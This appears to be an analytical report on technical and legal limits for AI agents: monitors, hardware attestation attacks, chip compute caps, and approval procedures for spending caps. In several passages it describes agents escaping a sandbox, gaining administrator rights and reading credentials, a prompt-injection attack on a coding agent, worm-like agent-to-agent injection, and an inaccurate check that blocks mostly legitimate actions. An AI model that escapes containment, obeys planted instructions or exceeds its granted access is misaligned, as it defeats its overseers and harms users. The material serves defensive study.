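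AEGIS, a research system, gives each agent a signed constraint profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and limits how much data it may read or send. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, the job scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. A monitor in each computer's kernel records which files the agent opens, where it connects and which programs it starts. The monitor's findings go once a second to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job.

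The verifier also compares agents with one another, and raises an alarm if one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards. This check could have exposed a shared folder used as a message board.

AEGIS detected all four types of attack that the researchers tried, in three trials each, about half a second after the attack began. By then, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, so an attacker could steal one before AEGIS reacted. The profile limits the size of a leak but doesn't prevent small ones, unlike a gate that checks each message before it leaves.

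The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitor slowed a program that only read files by 28.3%, which the researchers treat as a worst case. In simulations with mixed workloads, total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500.

AEGIS doesn't use hardware to sign its evidence. The evidence is reliable only if the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler are, and these all belong to the computing centre. The centre can use AEGIS to check its users' agents, but an outsider who doubts the centre learns little from the evidence, because the centre's administrators could alter the monitor.

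### How attackers forged the reports

All hardware attestation depends on keeping the processor's signing key secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can obtain this key. They built a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and observes the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 because they used second-hand parts.

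The researchers took a key from an Intel processor that counted as fully up to date and could use it to sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. AMD's protected virtual machines leaked secret keys too. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Two similar attacks from the previous month worked only with an older type of memory.

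The manufacturers don't promise to stop attackers who have physical access. Intel still considers such attacks out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no fix for the same reason (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, so this weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use. AMD does sometimes fix flaws outside its stated scope. In December 2025, it released updates for another flaw that requires physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

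The exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers. But it is a serious problem if the bank or a regulator wants to check on the machine's owner, who already has the physical access and kernel control that the attack requires.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack researchers presented in 2026, lets a malicious cloud host use software alone to read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The researchers say it worked every time. Omega relies on the same AMD technology, and the proof about its messages does not cover forged hardware reports.

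Since the physical attacks, some users have started to check where a processor is, or to accept reports only from particular processors in secure buildings. This makes physical attacks harder, but the user then has to trust whoever guards the building. Attestation was attractive partly because it seemed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Limits inside AI chips

Some researchers want to build limits into the chips that train and run AI models. A chip performs arithmetic and can't distinguish an agent's email to a colleague from one to a stranger, so these limits mostly restrict how much computing power someone can assemble, and where. The limits appeal to governments because a country that exports chips usually can't inspect them once they are abroad.

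One proposal is to cap the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so slow links make them harder to combine. US export rules from 2022 already took link speed into account, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip for China whose links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. This cap was easy to introduce and made training less efficient. But the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

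In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, described a stricter version called a fixed set. Each chip could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A small group could run a finished model but would take far too long to train a very large one. The limit would also hinder legitimate customers who later wanted to rearrange or expand their data centres.

James Petrie, David Dalrymple and others set out a more ambitious design in 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor would monitor the data going into and out of the AI chip and enforce agreed rules, such as a maximum amount of computation for one training run. The chip and the second processor would sit in a sealed enclosure that responds to tampering, for example by disabling the chip. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later by jointly signing an update. Two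 countries that don't trust each other could then each check that the other was complying.

The enclosure is meant to guard against the attackers that Intel and AMD exclude, but it was only a design. The hardest part is physical, because an AI chip needs strong cooling, a lot of power and fast connections, all of which have to pass through the enclosure. A government that wanted to open it could also spend far more than $1,000.

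In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors in chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. The mining limiter is partial evidence for this, since one mistake with one company's key lifted the limit on cards that customers already owned. If chips had a remote off switch, someone with a stolen key could shut down the ones that hospitals and power companies use.

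The objection is much weaker against a fixed cap on link speed, which has no remote command to steal. AI chips already accept software updates that their makers sign, so a valuable signing key exists whether or not anyone adds a limit. Requiring several independent signatures would make that key harder to misuse.

The Chip Security Act, the best-known US bill on the subject, is narrower than these proposals. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, it would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled AI chips, but not link caps or sealed enclosures. A chip could show roughly where it is by signing replies to a server at a known place. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only while the signing key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted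 the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip ran in another country.

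## Who should be able to change a limit, and what do fixed limits cost?

A company that removes a limit's off switch also loses the quick way to correct the limit when it is wrong. Suppose a developer compiles a daily spending cap of $1,000 into an agent's gateway, and the model's provider then doubles its prices. The agent now reaches the cap and stops around midday, although nobody has misused it. If the cap were a setting, an administrator could correct it in a minute. Because it is compiled in, the developer has to build, test and sign a new version, and the company has to install it on every machine. If the limit comes with a formal proof, the developer may also have to redo part of the proof, which took anywhere from a few days to about a person-year for the seL4 kernel.

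The developer can avoid most of this by fixing the mechanism and leaving the cap adjustable within a range. But someone still has to choose the range in advance, and that choice can be wrong too.

### When a safeguard blocks the rescue

Emergencies are a harder problem. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier approves actions for the user. Rehberger says the attack gets malicious code running 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious process and tried to end it, but the same classifier that had allowed the process to start blocked the command.

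One reply is that a limit should never block a step that only stops something, and that a person outside the agent should always be able to stop everything. This would have helped in Rehberger's case, but it doesn't help when other people depend on the agent's work. If a hospital's agent reaches its monthly cap while ordering blood after a train crash, stopping it harms patients, so someone needs to be able to let it continue.

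### Limits that people work around

People also look for ways around limits that block their work. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that users are "sure to disable" blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox without network access. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be supervising it differently rather than ignoring it.

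Users who can't turn off a built-in limit can still take their work elsewhere. An employee whose agent can't open a file may paste the contents into a personal account with another provider, where none of the company's limits apply.

Adam and colleagues tested how well one fixed set of rules fits different tasks. They recorded three sessions between a developer and an agent, each in a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed them all in Anthropic's sandbox without changing its rules.

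| Session | Wanted action | Unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Saving an access key and editing a shell start-up file | Blocked | Blocked (key saved in the wrong folder) |
| Writing code with a tool that secretly reports its use | Allowed | Allowed (report on confidential work) |
| Publishing a project on GitHub | Allowed | Allowed (project contains a secret key) |

The sandbox blocked one of the three wanted actions and allowed two of the three unwanted ones. The fixed rules forbade editing the start-up file, even though the user had asked for it, because such edits are usually suspicious.

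Their alternative keeps the check fixed but gives it new rules for each tool call. A program analyses a tool's code and lists every effect it can have, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives the rules for that call, and the analysis confirms that every effect is wrapped. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases.

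That is a good answer to the complaint that fixed limits are too blunt, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers assumed that correct rules were available for every call, and deciding on those rules is most of the problem. They also chose the three sessions themselves. In practice, tool developers would have to rewrite their tools, and users would need attestation to know that a remote server runs the code the program analysed.

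### Security staff who cannot see inside

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. Anthropic answered that the virtual machine that confines the agent also blocks the monitoring software. From outside, all of Cowork's activity looks like one opaque process.

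Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A log exported the next morning can help explain how a salary list left the company, but it can't stop the transfer. It may not explain the transfer either. Anthropic notes that if instructions planted in a web page led the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

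The company could install its monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained full control there could alter the monitor. A monitor at the boundary is safer from the agent and can inspect everything that leaves, though it can't detect which files the agent read beforehand. The boundary is probably the better place for most companies. A company whose compliance rules require live visibility into every machine may be unable to use a sealed agent, and Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this with customers early.

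### Checks that helped agents finish their work

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a case where limits increased the useful work agents did, contrary to the usual assumption behind all these objections. The agents handled airline bookings in τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Its airline tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the observed failures left the booking database wrong without any error message.

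Reddy and colleagues added four checks that run before the agent changes a booking. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. The others cover baggage charges, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. The checks are ordinary code that compares the request with the database. When a check blocks a request, it returns a reason to the agent, and the agent can try something else.

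| Test | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same tasks with new random seeds, 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| First test, the 26 tasks where a check refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| First test, the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain came mostly from tasks where a check had refused something, which is what we would expect if the checks caused the gain. The small rise on the other tasks could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues treat the GPT-5.2 result as only suggestive, because they didn't repeat it and its confidence interval is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

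The checks helped because a forbidden cancellation makes the final database wrong, so the task fails. They can only help this way when the tools don't enforce the policy themselves and code can tell from the database whether an action breaks a rule. In a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the checks added little. Sah and Sah found far worse results when they blocked unsafe actions in similar customer-service work, but they used different models and checks, so neither study settles how limits affect agents in general.

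The study also supports the worry about wrong limits. One of its four checks was right all 161 times it refused an action and produced nearly all of the gain. Another was right in 5% of its refusals, blocking about 19 legitimate actions for every violation it stopped. A developer who had built in all four without measuring each one separately would have needed a new release to remove the inaccurate one.

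These checks were not built-in limits either. If one crashed, the harness let the action through, the opposite of a fail-safe default. The result is therefore evidence about the value of correct rules. A version that blocked every action during a crash might complete fewer tasks.

### Is a better sandbox enough?

The drawbacks of fixed limits are easier to accept if the limits contain a dangerous agent. Green (2026) considers whether they do in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Green, a cryptographer who mostly avoids working on AI, describes the post as an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

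The best argument for sandboxes is that OpenAI's was poor. According to Green, when the package service crashed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a research cluster and were reading cloud passwords. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped from such a sandbox with the right harness. On this view, OpenAI neglected ordinary security, and known methods would have prevented the incident. The software executive writing in TechRadar agrees that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, though his company sells products in this field.

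Green counters that instructions agents left in the shared package cache changed what other agents did, even though the agents were in separate sandboxes. Personal agents that belong to different people could influence each other in the same way through email, Slack and shared documents. A message that hijacks one agent and makes it pass the message on would then spread like a computer worm, without breaking out of any sandbox. Green reports that OpenAI has shown models will pass on such messages, but that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

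Better sandboxes can't solve that problem, because an email agent has to read and send email. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that in most incidents it reviewed, the agent used network access that someone had granted on purpose or by mistake. One agent was able to cancel a stranger's gym booking because the gym's website didn't check who was making the request. A network limit could have prevented this only by blocking the gym's site, which would also have stopped the agent from booking anything there for its own user.

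Ptacek's argument is convincing for the escape at OpenAI, and Green's is convincing for agents that exchange messages as part of their job. Those agents need a boundary around the machine and also limits on what they may do through each permitted channel, such as the labels in FIDES. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* discusses seven sandbox escapes in coding tools, in which trusted software outside the sandbox acted on something the restricted agent had produced. The boundary therefore has to include every program that uses the agent's output.

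### Four ways to raise a spending cap

Suppose a travel company's agent rebooks passengers and can spend at most $10,000 a day. A storm closes an airport. By 6 p.m. the agent has spent $9,800, and 150 stranded passengers still need rooms and seats, which will cost about $250 per passenger, or $37,500 in total. To cover this, someone has to raise the cap to about $50,000 that night. No one can switch the cap off, but the company could have set up any of four procedures for changing it.

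| Procedure | Result tonight | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| New signed release from the developer | Probably too late, unless the developer has staff on call | Whoever controls the signing key |
| Approval by two of three managers | Works if two of them answer | Two managers acting together, or someone who deceives two |
| 24-hour delay before an increase takes effect | Too late | Anyone who can file a request that nobody will read |
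| Cap that can only go down | No increase possible before the daily reset | Anyone who can lower it to zero, or who controls the reset |

A signed release leaves the clearest record, because the developer can test the change and every customer can see which version is running. But the signature on the release with the $50,000 cap is still valid after the storm, so an administrator could reinstall that release months later unless it expires. Nvidia had the same problem with its mistaken driver.

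Approval by several people is the only procedure on the list designed for speed. Suppose each manager is reachable with probability 0.8 and would approve a fraudulent request with probability 0.1. A single approver would allow 80% of genuine requests and 10% of fraudulent ones. Requiring approval from two specific managers reduces these to 64% and 1%. With any two of three managers, the figures are 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90% and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 2.8%. Two of three therefore allows more genuine requests and fewer fraudulent ones than a single manager.

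The calculation assumes that the managers decide independently, which is less likely if all three have read the same alarming message that night. They may also be used to false alarms. Alderson's *ai safety vs security* quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed training environments that its monitors had correctly flagged. The request should therefore show figures from the gateway and the airline, not the agent's own summary. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

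A delay suits changes that are rarely urgent, such as adding to the list of countries where the agent may buy tickets. It gives honest staff time to cancel a bad request, but only if somebody reads the notices. An attacker would therefore file the request on the evening before a long holiday, when staff are less likely to read them.

With a cap that can only go down, the company would have to start every day at $50,000 and lower it to $10,000 on mornings when the weather looks fine. This protects well against an agent or attacker who wants to spend more, but it also makes sabotage easy, because anyone who can lower the cap can set it to zero and stop all rebooking until the next day.

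The company can combine these. Two of three managers could raise the cap to at most $60,000 until midnight. Anyone on duty could lower the cap immediately. Changing the $60,000 ceiling would require a signed release and a one-day delay. Two dishonest managers could still waste $60,000 in a day, but the company would know the size of that risk beforehand. The agent should have no part in any of these decisions. SC Media's commentary argues that an agent should never be able to give itself authority on the grounds that an action would help with its task, and that payments and changes to permissions need extra authorisation or a person's approval.

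### What the law requires

Few laws require a limit that the operator can't remove. The EU's AI Act comes close for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for sorting job applications but not most coding agents. Once these rules apply, Article 14 will require providers to design such systems so that a person can oversee and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The provider must build the oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the customer to put in place. Article 15 will require the system to be robust against errors and against outsiders who try to change how it behaves.

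So the Act requires a way for people to stop the system, but it doesn't forbid the operator from loosening other limits. Providers have to test the system and document the results, though in most cases they assess their own compliance. If a later change affects compliance and the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment, the system needs a new one. A provider that wants to let customers raise a cap therefore has a reason to state the permitted range from the start.

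The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, is much stricter. The manufacturer's risk assessment must establish the limits of a machine's safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a machine's control system changes its own behaviour, it must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". People must also be able to correct the machine at all times, so the regulation requires both fixed limits and a way to repair them.

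Rules for machinery such as industrial robots require an independent body to assess a product before sale if it uses machine learning that performs a safety function and keeps changing its own behaviour. The manufacturer must also make the machine record which versions of its safety software people install. These rules don't cover an agent that sends emails or pays invoices.

In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire independent auditors every year. The governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and includes neither requirement. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties.

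NIST has the most exact standard for a built-in limit, but almost nobody has to follow it. Its catalogue of security controls for US government systems includes a reference monitor that must meet Anderson's three requirements from 1972, stated in nearly his words. But agencies start from the catalogue's standard sets of controls, and none of those sets includes the reference monitor. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. As TechRadar's contributor points out, it deals with how an organisation governs itself and can't be used to grade a particular sandbox. In early 2026 NIST began a separate project on standards for agents.

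| Rule | Does it require a built-in limit? | Does it require evidence that the limit works? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Partly: a way for people to stop the system | Yes, mostly through self-assessment | National market authorities |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for safety functions | Yes, from an independent body for some self-changing systems | National market authorities |
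| California SB 53 | No | Partly: published accounts of testing | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Partly: published accounts of testing | State authorities |
| NIST guidance | Only if an organisation selects that control | Only if an organisation selects that control | Nobody, for private companies |

Outside the machinery rules, the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to reveal. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens commends OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing reports on the incidents they disclosed in July, but notes that outsiders can't fully verify them. He understands why a company might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, since attackers would read the description too, but he thinks more reviewers would find more flaws. Inspectors bound to secrecy could examine the design without publishing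 it, and a law could require a company to let them in without prescribing how its sandbox must work.
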